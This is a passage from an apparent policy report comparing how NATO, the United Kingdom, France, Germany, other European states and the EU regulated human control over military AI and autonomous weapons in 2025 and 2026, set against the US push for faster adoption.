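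This closely resembles Hegseth's argument against delay, but Vandier did not take it from him. In February 2025, almost a year before the memo, he was already warning that forces must "adapt at speed and at scale" or die. His main example was Ukraine, as it is now. He also said that AI would make human decisions faster and better, not fewer. He has not withdrawn this in his later remarks, and at a NATO conference in November 2026 he called trust in AI agents and decision-making tools "the most important thing", according to The News' *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare*.

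NATO is planning a network of drones, sensors and satellites along its eastern border, from northern Finland to the Black Sea. Major Ben Schiff of the US Army, who manages the network's data system, gave the most specific description of the human role. He said that software should take over the dull work of flying while people decide what a drone will hit, because no army has a million pilots to fly a million drones. Știrile ProTV's *Politico*, which carries his remarks, reports that full autonomy is not the aim. Schiff was describing the plans for one project, and a later commander could change them without breaking any of the six principles.

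Members' positions inside NATO are harder to establish because the alliance does not publish its negotiating drafts. A government could have asked for stronger wording on human control in Ankara and given way without the public knowing. In June 2026, however, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war*, citing the Financial Times, reported that British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. It said other NATO countries, which it did not name, were also debating looser limits. NATO's principles would not prevent members from relaxing their national rules in this way, since the principles never required a human to choose each target.

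## The United Kingdom

Since 2022, the Ministry of Defence's published policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and each project has to work out what that means. This is less strict than the rule Semafor described in June 2026, when it reported that British officials might stop requiring humans to choose every target. The ministry was still using the 2022 wording at the end of 2026, although the armed forces minister had said in May that Britain must be able to take the human out of the process. The ministry had been trying to field AI faster for years before Washington adopted its speed-first policy.

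### The rules in force

The current policy is the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which accompanied a wider defence AI strategy. It has five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. In the same document, the ministry said it wanted to "exploit AI comprehensively" and bring the best AI tools into service faster, though not for their own sake. British ministers were asking for both speed and safeguards three and a half years before Hegseth's memo.

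In June 2023 a former cabinet minister, Theresa Villiers, asked the government to agree that weapons should always be under direct human control and never operate autonomously. James Cartlidge, then a defence minister, did not agree. He promised context-appropriate human involvement and said Britain had no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and no intention of developing them, according to Anews' *UK minister* (2023). The word "fully" leaves unclear whether his statement covers a weapon that picks its own targets inside an area its commander has chosen.

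Staff apply the policy through JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers everyone in the ministry who develops, buys or uses AI. In the text, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks recommended practice.

The ministry bases the directive on the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", but says that people exercise this control through context-appropriate involvement, so what counts as meaningful control varies with the context. It declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because compliance depends on how a system works, not on what it does. It accepts that some ideas might be impossible to carry out ethically, but thinks a project can usually find a way. Like the Americans, the British regulate the process and do not ban any class of weapon.

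### A targeting tool under JSP 936

Suppose the army wants software that scans drone footage, marks vehicles it classifies as enemy artillery and ranks them for an officer, who decides what to strike. The Pentagon's special review would not apply to it, but JSP 936 would, because the ministry lists object recognition in surveillance systems and AI in decision-support tools as examples of what the directive covers.

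The project team starts with legal advice and an ethical risk assessment. It must identify everyone the tool could affect, including civilians and the people the tool might help to target. It must also identify its organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for ethical assurance across all the organisation's AI projects.

The next step is the risk rating, which runs from minor to critical and combines the likely harm with its probability. The directive does not name one official to set it, but the project's senior leaders must review the risks with advice from qualified staff and keep evidence of their decisions. The rating covers the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if all safeguards work as intended. If a targeting tool mistakes a farm lorry for a rocket launcher, people could die, but a team that expects the officer to catch most such errors can give the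 tool a lower rating, which requires a less senior signature.

Critical risks go to the ministry's Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of its top civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Severe risks apparently go to the same people. Major risks go to a central body such as the committee that approves investments. The army could approve moderate or minor risks itself and delegate the decision further down.

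The directive requires teams to refer projects that use AI in "kinetic effects", or physical force, to the ministry's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit when the risk is high enough that the department's most senior leaders are responsible for it. The directive does not make clear whether this rule covers software that proposes targets but does not strike them.

Before approval, the team must record where people are involved and who is accountable in each setting where the army will use the tool. If the army later moves the tool from open country to a town, the team must reassess both.

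The testing rules are the most detailed part:

- The developers need separate data for training the model, testing it and verifying the result, and an independent team does the verification.
- They must test the tool across the conditions it was designed for, including the edges. For this tool that might mean dusk, or artillery under camouflage nets.
- They must show that it behaves safely when conditions fall outside its design, such as heavy snow.
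- After each update, they must test the old functions as well as the new ones.

Under JSP 936, the team sets performance targets for its own tool, as there is no standard pass mark. It must then show that the tool meets those targets, with greater confidence where failure would be more dangerous. If human analysts did the job before, the team must consider whether their standard is still good enough.

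The rule on updates, which requires repeat tests, would be hardest to follow for a force that copied Hegseth's target of deploying new commercial models within 30 days. A British team could in principle meet that target, but it would have to complete the tests within the 30 days.

Users must monitor the tool's performance once it is in service and withdraw it if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. When AI supports risky decisions, an expert "should" make additional checks on its output. This is only a recommendation, so an officer could act on a proposed target without a second expert checking it and still comply with every compulsory part of the directive.

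A project that cannot meet some of the requirements may also "tailor" the directive if it assesses and manages the extra risk. When the ministry published the directive, it called much of the text an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet.

The ministry has since done some of the work. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that by 2025 each of the ministry's major organisations had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure staff know where to take concerns. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a later handbook from the Defence AI Centre on how developers and suppliers should produce the evidence JSP 936 calls for. These steps go further than the general promises most governments have published, although the appointments do not show that any officer has stopped a project.

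### The digital targeting web

The main AI project in the government's June 2025 plan for the armed forces, the Strategic Defence Review, was a "digital targeting web". Parliament's science and technology office, POST, describes it as connected systems that link weapons and let commanders choose and attack targets faster. POST compares it with Ukraine's DELTA network, which the Ukrainian government said supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025.

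The government wants a wider network across the armed forces by 2027, but defence minister Luke Pollard told MPs on 10 December 2025 that there was no target date for full implementation (Pollard (2025), in *Military Intelligence*). The first elements were due in 2026. In January, Pollard (2026), in another answer titled *Military Intelligence*, said these would digitise selected targeting processes. Later that month he reported that work towards 2027 was under way and included a new Defence Targeting Enterprise Office to coordinate it (Pollard). When an MP asked in April which month the first elements would arrive, Pollard (2026), in *Navy*, said only that they were due in 2026.

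Hundreds of soldiers used the targeting web in an exercise in May 2026, as part of the army's Project Asgard. *UK DIP 2026* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that on 30 June the government added £1.8 billion for the web in its Defence Investment Plan, to speed up the steps from finding a target to striking it. In a July question to the Ministry of Defence (2026), an MP cited another figure from the plan, £420 million for the connections and infrastructure behind a "UK sovereign" targeting web. That money is part of a £5.5 billion budget for the ministry's digital networks. The sums may overlap, so adding them could overstate the cost.

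Risks are harder to assess in a network like this than in the single tool described above. If recognition software misreads a vehicle, the error can pass into planning software and then to the crew of a missile launcher, and people at each stage may assume that someone earlier has checked it. JSP 936 requires teams to consider such cascading failures, but each use is still approved separately, so the officer who approves one component may know little about the next.

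### Palantir and the partnerships of 2026

In September 2025 the ministry agreed a strategic partnership with Palantir, the American company behind NATO's Maven system, to develop AI for military planning and targeting. Hegseth's memo came almost four months later, so again it cannot have been the cause. Britain already had reasons to buy from American companies, including close military ties with the United States and the lack of a domestic supplier of comparable size.

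Under JSP 936, foreign AI has to meet the same standard as British AI. The senior officer for responsible AI must be satisfied that it complies with the 2022 policy and must have a statement of ethical assurance. The ministry warns staff that evidence can be harder to get from outside suppliers, and recommends that contracts cover access to data and algorithms. It also wants staff to check whether foreign export controls could stop Britain from modifying or operating what it buys. A contract that left these points to the supplier would weaken the safeguards even if the rules stayed the same.

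Spending in 2026 went well beyond targeting. The Defence Investment Plan includes more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). On 10 June the Chief of the Defence Staff, Britain's most senior officer, announced a Rapid AI Delivery Task Force. He seemed worried about the technology as well as about falling behind. He argued that AI would transform warfare at least as much as the internet had, but admitted to a slight, secret hope that its exponential growth would turn out to have limits (the Ministry of Defence's *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026)).

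Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that summer, continued in the same direction. On 24 August he signed a deal with Ukraine that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. On 22 September he announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States, which War on the Rocks says is meant to increase interoperability, use AI for defence and protect critical infrastructure.

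### What ministers said about Washington and human control

Four days after Hegseth's memo, an MP asked what the Pentagon's adoption of the Grok chatbot, including on classified networks, would mean for joint operations. Pollard (2026) replied on 21 January, in *Military Intelligence*, that how the Americans manage technology in their own systems was "a matter for them". This is the closest a British minister is known to have come to commenting on the new US strategy, and the reply neither praises nor criticises it. The reply also leaves open how joint operations would be affected, although British officers in a joint headquarters may have to act on what those American systems produce. No British minister is known to have commented in Parliament on the order to update Directive 3000.09.

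Ministers have been more willing to discuss British rules. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times in late May that it must be possible to remove the human from the process when necessary, because Britain's opponents would not accept the same limits. The Greek news site in.gr, which carried his remarks in *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), reports that he meant exceptional cases. He pointed out that some British missile systems can already find and hit targets with limited human intervention, and insisted that his position was consistent with government policy.

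His position is defensible on the published wording. A commander who sets the area, time limit and type of target before launch is involved in a way that could suit the context, and JSP 936 names limits on space, time and function as ways to keep a system within bounds. But a voter who had heard Cartlidge's promise in 2023 would probably not have expected this. It is also hard to see how a person controls a weapon's effects after leaving the process, unless control means only the decisions made beforehand. That reading would bring the British phrase close to the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

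The ministry may have been considering a formal change. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* reports that the ministry opened a review of its rules on autonomous systems in February 2026 because it thought they were outdated. This is weak evidence, because TecnoAndroid is an Italian technology site and does not name a document. It does fit what Semafor reported in June. JSP 936 was in any case due for a review by about November 2026, two years after publication.

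The government has since published no change to its central rule. After the Geneva conference in November, Pollard told Parliament that people must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of force, and he again promised context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that detect, select and engage targets, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. The government has added staff and guidance to apply the rule, while at least one minister has interpreted it more loosely than his predecessors did in public.

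| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | UK | Policy on "context-appropriate human involvement" |
| November 2024 | UK | JSP 936 |
| June 2025 | UK | Strategic Defence Review and targeting web |
| September 2025 | UK | Palantir partnership |
| 9 January 2026 | US | Hegseth's AI memo |
| February 2026 | UK | Reported start of a review of rules on autonomy |
| Late May 2026 | UK | Carns's remarks on removing the human |
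| 5 June 2026 | US | Order to update Directive 3000.09 |
| 10 June 2026 | UK | Rapid AI Delivery Task Force |
| 30 June 2026 | UK | Defence Investment Plan |
| 22 September 2026 | UK and US | AI and autonomy partnership |

The main British decisions on speed came before the memo, and the investment plan largely pays for them. Carns spoke before Trump ordered the directive's revision and cited Britain's adversaries as his reason. American policy may have made it easier for him to make that argument, but the war in Ukraine, where both sides reportedly use drones that can find their own targets, is enough to explain it.

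### The dispute over speed and safeguards

The government argues that safeguards help it adopt AI faster. When it published JSP 936, the ministry rejected the idea that ethics is a barrier to innovation, writing that this "could not be further from the truth". A team that looks for problems early avoids rebuilding a system later, and officers who trust a tool use it with less hesitation. Hegseth, by contrast, saw testing partly as an obstacle. In February, Pollard (2026), in *Defence*, applied the British argument to targeting, saying that AI could make decisions faster and better informed while fully complying with Britain's legal obligations.

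The argument is reasonable for software that sorts images, since an analyst with more time can check more of them. It is weaker if the ministry uses the saved time to strike sooner, and the Defence Investment Plan promises that kind of speed.

A House of Lords committee had already made the best-known parliamentary challenge in December 2023, when it told ministers to "proceed with caution" and concluded that they had not kept their promise of an ambitious, safe and responsible approach. It wanted meaningful human control at every stage of a weapon's life, a working definition of autonomous weapons and a ban on AI in nuclear command systems. According to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*, the government replied that caution already "mirrors the MoD’s approach to AI adoption", and that no other approach would give it the capability it needed.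 Critics complained that the reply merely confirmed decisions the government had already taken. JSP 936, which followed within the year, calls for human control throughout a system's life, but it describes autonomous systems in general terms and does not say which weapons would be too autonomous to accept.

MPs have been more interested in whether Britain can build enough military AI than in its legal and ethical risks. The Commons Defence Committee's report explains that it chose not to repeat the Lords' work on autonomous weapons and instead examined the country's capacity to develop and deploy AI. Individual MPs have continued to raise those risks. At an event in Parliament on the Strategic Defence Review, the Labour MP Markus Campbell-Savours said that Britain had not fully engaged with them. The campaign group UNA-UK notes that the review predicts competitors are "unlikely to adhere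 to common ethical standards" but does not set out how Britain will ensure its own adherence. Another group, Article 36, criticised the government for not joining the 2025 statement that supported treaty negotiations.

Researchers' most serious objection is that human approval of strikes can become a formality. War on the Rocks gives this warning and cites reports that Israeli officers in Gaza spent 20 seconds reviewing a target that AI had identified. It also describes an American strike on a school in Iran, where the target reportedly came from an algorithm working with old data and nobody caught the mistake. The commentary calls for mandatory testing, which JSP 936 already formally requires. But the directive's risk ratings assume that safeguards work, and an officer who has only 20 seconds to review a target is a poor safeguard. The ministry could meet much of this objection by testing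 the officer and the software together, under realistic time pressure, before it sets the rating.

Dependence on American suppliers worries even people who do not object to military AI. Some British policymakers fear a "kill switch", meaning that Washington or a company could cut off a system British forces rely on. Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, argues that Britain can develop advanced technology without giving up its autonomy or the alliance. The government is funding a "sovereign" targeting web, which suggests that it partly shares the concern, even as it signs new agreements with Washington.

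Outsiders also have trouble checking the ministry's assurances. In *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), Iain Overton, who runs the research charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors. The organisations that own AI projects send yearly assurance statements to a senior civil servant, but JSP 936 does not require them to publish these. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) also says that the ministry fails to record civilian harm. If he is right, the monitoring that JSP 936 requires could miss the most serious errors, because nobody would count the people a tool had helped to kill by mistake.

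## France, Germany, other European states and the European Union

France and Germany sped up their purchases of AI and armed drones in 2025 and 2026, and both still reject weapons that escape human control. Unlike Britain and NATO, they have bought mostly from European companies. Their governments attribute the faster pace to the war in Ukraine and the risk of depending on foreign technology. They barely mention American policy on military AI, and several of the main decisions came before Hegseth's memo. The position of Poland and the Baltic states is less clear, because they stayed off the A Coruña list and no public explanation is known. The European Union helps pay for new equipment but leaves the rules for using it to its members.

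### The weapons France rejects and the ones it allows

France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapon systems (SALA) but allows lethal weapon systems that have some autonomous functions and stay under human command (SALIA). The Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces ministry, drew this distinction in April 2021. Florence Parly, then the minister, had put the policy in popular terms in 2019, when she said that Terminator would not march in the 14 July parade.

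A 2026 French Senate report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (SALA, its French acronym) as one that can identify, select and attack a target without human supervision and outside a chain of command. By this definition, the system could also change its own behaviour or objectives beyond its original programming. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so France gives up little by rejecting it.

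French policy permits much of what the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 regulates, although it sounds stricter. Suppose a French officer sends a drone to search a valley for rocket launchers for half an hour. The officer has set the mission, area and time limit, and can call the drone off. According to the senators, this drone is a SALIA even if it chooses which launcher to attack. The Pentagon would class it as an autonomous weapon and would normally require senior officials to approve it.

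French parliamentary documents also disagree about whether a person must approve each attack. The senators write that with a SALIA the human no longer authorises every use of force ("in the loop") but sets limits beforehand, supervises the system and can interrupt it ("on the loop"). A report from the French National Assembly, the lower house, accepts a SALIA only if a human makes the final decision to attack. The drone in the valley meets the senators' standard but probably not the deputies'. An ally therefore cannot tell from the acronym alone how much control a French officer will have.

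The government promises "appropriate human control", which it considers more practical than the campaigners' "meaningful human control". But "appropriate" is also the key word in the American formula, and it is just as flexible here, so the government's phrase does not settle the matter.

In an opinion of 14 January 2025, six days before Trump returned to office, the ethics committee moved further towards automation. It expected that intense wars, and attacks with more drones or missiles than a crew can handle, would force armies to automate some functions. Aurélien Saintoul, a left-wing deputy, said the opinion allows forces to adjust the degree of automation to circumstances, which he considers a problem close to that of fully autonomous weapons. Jean-Louis Roumégas, a Green deputy, finds French doctrine too unclear about weapons with adjustable autonomy.

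### A treaty resolution and a call for fewer rules

On 15 July 2026 the French National Assembly's foreign affairs committee approved a non-binding resolution calling on the government to support a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons and a common European position. The Assembly's *Compte rendu n° 80* (2026) records that every vote cast was in favour, though it lists only twelve committee members as present. Speakers from the far-right National Rally to the radical left supported the text.

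Pierre Pribetich, the Socialist deputy who steered the text, wanted "effective" human control and opposed the word "appropriate". In his definition, control is effective when a person:

- understands enough about how the system works and where it fails
- can monitor its results and detect errors
- has the time and means to intervene
- has the power to change, ignore or stop what the system does.

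Pribetich's test is more demanding than most official wording because it covers the conditions under which a person decides. The twenty-second checks reported from Gaza, which Saintoul raised in the debate, would fail it because the officers didn't have enough time to find a reason to say no, even though they could have done so.

The resolution nevertheless keeps the French exception. Its definition of the weapons to ban leaves out SALIA, whose regulated use "remains conceivable". *Amendement n° AE9* (Lecoq, 2026) proposed deleting that passage because the distinction could cause confusion, but nobody moved it in committee. The centre-right Horizons group said it would vote for the resolution provided the text preserved this balance. The deputies could agree on a treaty partly because their version would not ban the weapons France is most likely to buy.

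The Assembly's own report casts doubt on whether the line will hold. According to the report, once governments set a threshold, they have an incentive to build weapons just below it and keep the ability to increase their autonomy quickly in a war. If a weapon runs on software, that increase might need no new hardware. The report also warns that automated reactions could raise the risk of unintended escalation, which France had covered only briefly in its reply to the UN Secretary-General.

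The senators drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same battlefield. They recommend developing "ever more autonomous" systems for defence, especially against drones, without adding rules that would leave France behind. They would regulate use but prohibit no research. They point out that armies already have "fire and forget" missiles, which pursue a target after launch without help from the operator. They add that when drones fight drones, the direct question is no longer whether a machine may use lethal force against people. That argument holds when nobody is below, but it is weaker over a town, where falling wreckage can kill someone.

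The senators' position is the closest the French parliament has come to the adoption-first framing. They justify it by the speed of modern attacks and by competitors with fewer scruples. They treat the United States as a technological rival rather than a model for rules, and they urge France to start work at once on combat drones that fly alongside piloted aircraft because the Americans are ahead. They also credit Washington with reaffirming human supervision over the use of force, which suggests they are not following Hegseth.

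Neither house of parliament decides French diplomacy. Pribetich told his colleagues that their vote would give the government an indication. Four months later, France reportedly argued in Geneva for a voluntary document.

### A defence AI agency and a French supplier

The French Ministry of the Armed Forces published an AI strategy on 8 March 2024 and set up its defence AI agency, AMIAD, that May, twenty months before Hegseth's memo. The agency's mission is to accelerate the use of AI across the ministry. According to the ministry's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA*, AMIAD works from two sites, Bruz in Brittany and Palaiseau near Paris, and must preserve French sovereignty while using the best available products.

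AMIAD has grown more slowly than planned. The ministry expected it to have 300 staff by 2026, but the Senate counted 202 in March of that year, including 29 researchers, and gives 2027 as the new date for passing 300. The agency also has a unit that assesses algorithms meant for weapons and other defence systems. The unit examines the whole system, including how a person can supervise it or take back control. Being inside the agency responsible for faster deployment keeps the unit close to the engineers, but may make it harder for the unit to reject a system.

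The French company Mistral AI is the main supplier of language models. AMIAD signed a first protocol with Mistral in March 2025, at an event where the minister also launched a programme for autonomous robots that work in packs, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces reported. A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The ministry announced the agreement on 8 January 2026, the day before Hegseth signed his memo.

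Marchandon (2026), in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, reports that the agreement lets the armed forces and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission use Mistral's models, software and services. AMIAD oversees the agreement, and the products will run on French infrastructure. A model on the ministry's own computers can keep working if a supplier or a foreign government cuts off an online service, and secret data do not have to leave the country. In September 2025 the ministry received a supercomputer, Asgard, for training and running models on classified material.

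France's plans with Mistral AI extend beyond office work to joint research on subjects including robotics, automation and embedded systems, according to Mistral's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026). Mistral is also working with Thales, Safran.AI and Airbus on Arcadia, which they intend as a French alternative to Maven. If Arcadia succeeds, French officers could have targeting support comparable to NATO's without relying on Palantir. Bad data would still be a risk with a French supplier. The senators illustrate that risk with the American strike on a school in Iran, which several sources have blamed on Maven, though the senators do not assign responsibility.

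The pack of robots became Pendragon, a project meant to give the French army an experimental robotic combat unit by 2027. About twenty ground and air vehicles would cooperate, and software would revise their tactical plan in real time. AMIAD told the senators that the software will eventually propose tactics that are new to French doctrine, which officers are still adapting for the trials. An officer would have to judge proposals that no manual describes, possibly within minutes, which is a harder form of control than stopping a drone that has flown outside its area.

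France's armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an "essential security interest" in June 2026. She said the ministry must be sovereign in designing and using its systems and must control its dependencies, according to AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle l'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*. EU treaties let members depart from ordinary procurement rules to protect such interests, so the label could make it easier to favour French companies.

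French spending does not yet match these speeches. France secured €15.1 billion from SAFE, an EU loan scheme for defence, and plans to spend €490 million of it on drones and none on AI or counter-drone equipment. The senators think France lags more in doctrine and organisation than in technology. They also found no settled plan for financing Pendragon after 2027.

### Germany's first attack drones

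According to the Senate report, Germany takes the same basic position as France on fully autonomous weapons. The German coalition agreement of 2021 rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely outside human control. Neither formulation rules out weapons that are only partly outside it. A French deputy placed Germany with France, Britain and Japan in the debate over a treaty, between the states that want an immediate ban and the United States, which considers existing law sufficient.

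Calibre Defence's *Bundeswehr's 45th Panzer Brigade to get loitering munitions* reports that the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, began their purchases in early April 2025 with attack drones from two German companies, which they planned to evaluate by the end of the year. In November 2025 the head of the army, Christian Freuding, said he wanted a first battery (60 to 150 soldiers) of medium-range drones ready by 2027 and five more by 2029.

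On 25 February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved the first large orders, worth about €540 million. Each company will deliver several thousand drones, and the brigade Germany is stationing in Lithuania will receive them first. The table combines those orders with a later plan reported in Table.Media's *The federal government plans to purchase Rheinmetall combat drones* (2026).

| Supplier | Drone | First order | Upper limit |
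|---|---|---|---|
| Helsing | HX-2 | About €270 million | €1 billion |
| Stark Defence | Virtus | About €270 million | €1 billion |
| Rheinmetall | Attack drones | Planned in April 2026 | €2.4 billion |

Militarnyi's *Bundestag Cuts Funding for Kamikaze Drones for German Army* presents the decision as a cut from €4.4 billion to €2 billion. But if the Rheinmetall purchase reaches its full value, the three limits still total €4.4 billion. The committee would then have limited dependence on any one company more than it limited the number of drones.

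The committee also required the ministry to report on the contracts and to get parliament's approval again before ordering more, according to MOPO's *„Wichtiger Schritt“: Bundeswehr bekommt Kamikazedrohnen*. Because the Bundeswehr set its own specifications, it will receive different versions from the ones Ukraine uses. These no longer count as proven in combat, so they have to pass extensive German tests. Germany accepted some delay in return for those checks, whereas Hegseth has attacked testing "blockers".

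The reported conditions concern money, oversight and performance, and none of them limits autonomy. dpa-AFX's *Haushaltsausschuss billigt Kamikazedrohnen für Bundeswehr* gives the best public account of the human role. Drones of this type circle over an area until someone assigns them a target and orders the attack by data link, and then they fly to it. By that account, a person chooses every target. But the article describes this type of weapon in general, so it doesn't show that the contract requires a person to choose.

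Jamming could make that arrangement hard to maintain. If an enemy blocks the data link before anyone has assigned a target, the drone has to return, crash or find a target by itself. In the French committee, Pribetich described Helsing's HX-2 as an autonomous drone, which suggests that some politicians already expect it to do more than follow an operator's commands. The Bundeswehr could require drones that lose the link to break off, but it would then abandon some attacks that Ukrainian or Russian forces might complete.

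The public argument in Germany was about Stark's ownership. The Greens objected to Peter Thiel, an American investor close to Trump who owns a stake in the company. Their budget expert, Sebastian Schäfer, complained that the government had no findings of its own about who owned a company that was about to receive a large contract. Defence minister Boris Pistorius said that he "expressly" shared the concerns about Thiel, but that the relevant question was whether Thiel could influence the company's operations (dpa-AFX's *Haushaltsausschuss befasst sich mit Kamikazedrohnen für Bundeswehr* (2026)). Stark said Thiel had no such influence and no blocking minority.

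IMI, a German antimilitarist research group, complained before the vote that people were discussing whether the country's first dedicated attack drones worked, with hardly any political debate about buying them. The group opposes the purchase on principle, but press reports support this complaint. The budget committee effectively restrained the government on cost, while the human role in an attack received little attention.

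Pistorius was cautious about rushing. He said the Bundeswehr was learning from the Ukrainians, but that nobody knew whether drones would still dominate war in five years. If the German government had believed delay was the greater danger, it would have had less reason to stress that uncertainty or to accept new approval for each further order.

### Poland, the Baltic states and the Netherlands

Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania sponsored the UN resolution on military AI in 2025 but are not on the list of governments that endorsed the A Coruña text. None of the four is known to have given a reason. Their closeness to Russia may make them unwilling to accept even voluntary limits, but the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

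On 16 December 2025 eight eastern members of the EU met in Helsinki and called Russia "the most significant, direct and long-term threat", according to Notes from Poland's *Eight eastern EU member states meet for inaugural security summit in Helsinki* (2025). Seven weeks later four of them, Bulgaria, Finland, Romania and Sweden, endorsed the A Coruña text, while Poland and the three Baltic states did not. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, was among the endorsers, so the shared view of the threat cannot alone explain why the other four did not sign up.

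Slovakia's absence from the list supports the same conclusion, because PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, describes its stance on Russia as much more ambivalent than Poland's. Ukraine is the most striking name on the list, since it endorsed the text while fighting a war in which both sides depend on drones. Spain's Foreign Ministry does not record why. But if the country with the most urgent need for autonomous weapons could accept the recommendations, the Polish and Baltic governments could probably have done so without slowing their own forces.

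Of the four, only Lithuania has objected to strict rules on record, in its 2025 reply to the UN. Poland accepted some prohibitions in the 2023 draft articles, and all four have agreed to NATO's principles. Their joint statements have been mainly about Russia. The *Gdańsk Declaration*, which they issued with Finland, Romania and Sweden, calls the eastern flank the "first line of defence". A government that sees the flank this way has its own reason to want weapons quickly, whatever Washington recommends.

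The Netherlands, which started REAIM, endorsed the A Coruña text, and the French Senate counts it among the countries that share France's position on fully autonomous weapons. That position allows a wide range of purchases, so Dutch diplomacy is a poor guide to what Dutch troops will use. Judging whether the Netherlands keeps its commitments would require checking whether its contracts include the audit trails and pre-deployment risk assessments it recommends to others.

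### The European Union's money and its missing rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion exists because members kept those subjects largely under national control, not because of the speed-first policy. The act requires effective human oversight of certain high-risk civilian systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but sets no requirements for software used only to rank missile targets. Pribetich took his standard of "effective" control partly from the act, which shows that European civilian law can still influence the debate about military AI.

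In a 2018 resolution, the European Parliament called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. It returned to the subject in 2021, but its resolutions are not binding. The 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which finances joint research, has more force. It bars the fund from financing lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over decisions to strike people, though it allows work on defences against them. Governments can still develop such weapons with their own money.

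Since 2025 the EU has put most of its effort into equipment. A white paper of March 2025 listed AI and drones among the priorities for European rearmament. The EU then set up SAFE, a scheme that offers up to €150 billion in loans, mainly for joint purchases. Each government decides what to request, so such a scheme does not automatically produce military AI, as France's choices show. The eight states that met in Helsinki asked for a common EU defence project for the eastern border.

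The European Commission's 2026 proposal for AGILE, a programme for "agile, rapid" defence innovation, comes closest to the American interest in speed. It reached the Bundestag's defence committee in July (Bundestag 2026). However, a government can support fast innovation without relaxing its tests or its rules on force, and NATO had already treated these as separate matters when it set its deadlines in 2025.

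European projects may also spread technical practices between armies. France is gradually opening Pendragon to foreign partners through an EU framework and hopes other countries will adopt its standards. It has also proposed a NATO centre for defence AI in Rennes, which could open in 2027, although the United States wants fewer such centres. Standards written there would influence how allied systems exchange data, and perhaps how they return control to a person.

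### Ukraine, American protection and the American example

European governments would probably have moved faster even without Hegseth's memo. The dates and the reasons they gave are better evidence of this than their tone, since almost every defence ministry now talks about speed.

| Date | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | France creates AMIAD | Faster use of AI, with French sovereignty |
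| 14 January 2025 | French ethics committee expects more automation | Intense war and mass attacks |
| April 2025 | Germany buys attack drones for testing | Testing and qualification |
| 16 December 2025 | France concludes the Mistral agreement | Use of AI on French infrastructure |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth issues his memo | Moving too slowly is the greater risk |
| 25 February 2026 | Germany approves large drone orders | Lessons from Ukraine |
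| June 2026 | France declares defence AI an essential security interest | Control of dependencies |

Germany's large order came after the memo, so its timing alone doesn't rule out American influence. But the Bundeswehr had been testing the drones since the previous spring, and Freuding had announced his timetable in November. Pistorius cited Ukraine when the committee approved the money.

The war in Ukraine also explains why governments want autonomy as well as large numbers of drones. According to a summary of the French Senate report, forces there use 15,000 drones a day, and Ukraine built 4.5 million in 2025. Jamming blocks almost all radio links and satellite navigation in some areas. An operator who loses the video picture can no longer steer, so engineers give the drone software that recognises the ground below it or follows a target over the last stretch. Each improvement solves a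 military problem but also takes a decision away from the operator, so armed forces can end up with more autonomy without holding any theory about the merits of fast adoption.

The French deputies used the war in Ukraine to argue for a treaty. Pribetich said that drones were becoming cheaper and more capable while safeguards were lagging behind. Michel Guiniot of the National Rally said the Ukrainian embassy had told deputies that robots able to kill autonomously had operated there since 2024 without a legal framework. The war gives governments a strong reason to automate, but it does not determine whether they also accept limits, and the deputies and the senators recommended different rules in response to it.

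Doubts about American protection explain the choice of suppliers better than they explain the speed. In its defence strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon tells European allies to take primary responsibility for their conventional defence, with "critical but more limited" American support. Clapp and Engel (2026) report in *The United States' 2026 National Defence Strategy* that one European expert responded by recommending replacing American intelligence and long-range strike capabilities where possible, and building command arrangements that could work independently. European targeting software would fit that advice, since an army that had to fight without the Americans could not count on American data or companies.

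France already wanted sovereign defence AI in 2024, before the election that returned Trump to power, and its first protocol with Mistral came ten months before the new US strategy. Trump's return therefore did not create the French argument, though it may have made it more persuasive to others. In Germany, the unease is visible in the quarrel over Thiel, a shareholder whose nationality and politics became an issue in a contract with a German company. His stake also shows that buying from a European supplier does not necessarily exclude American investors.

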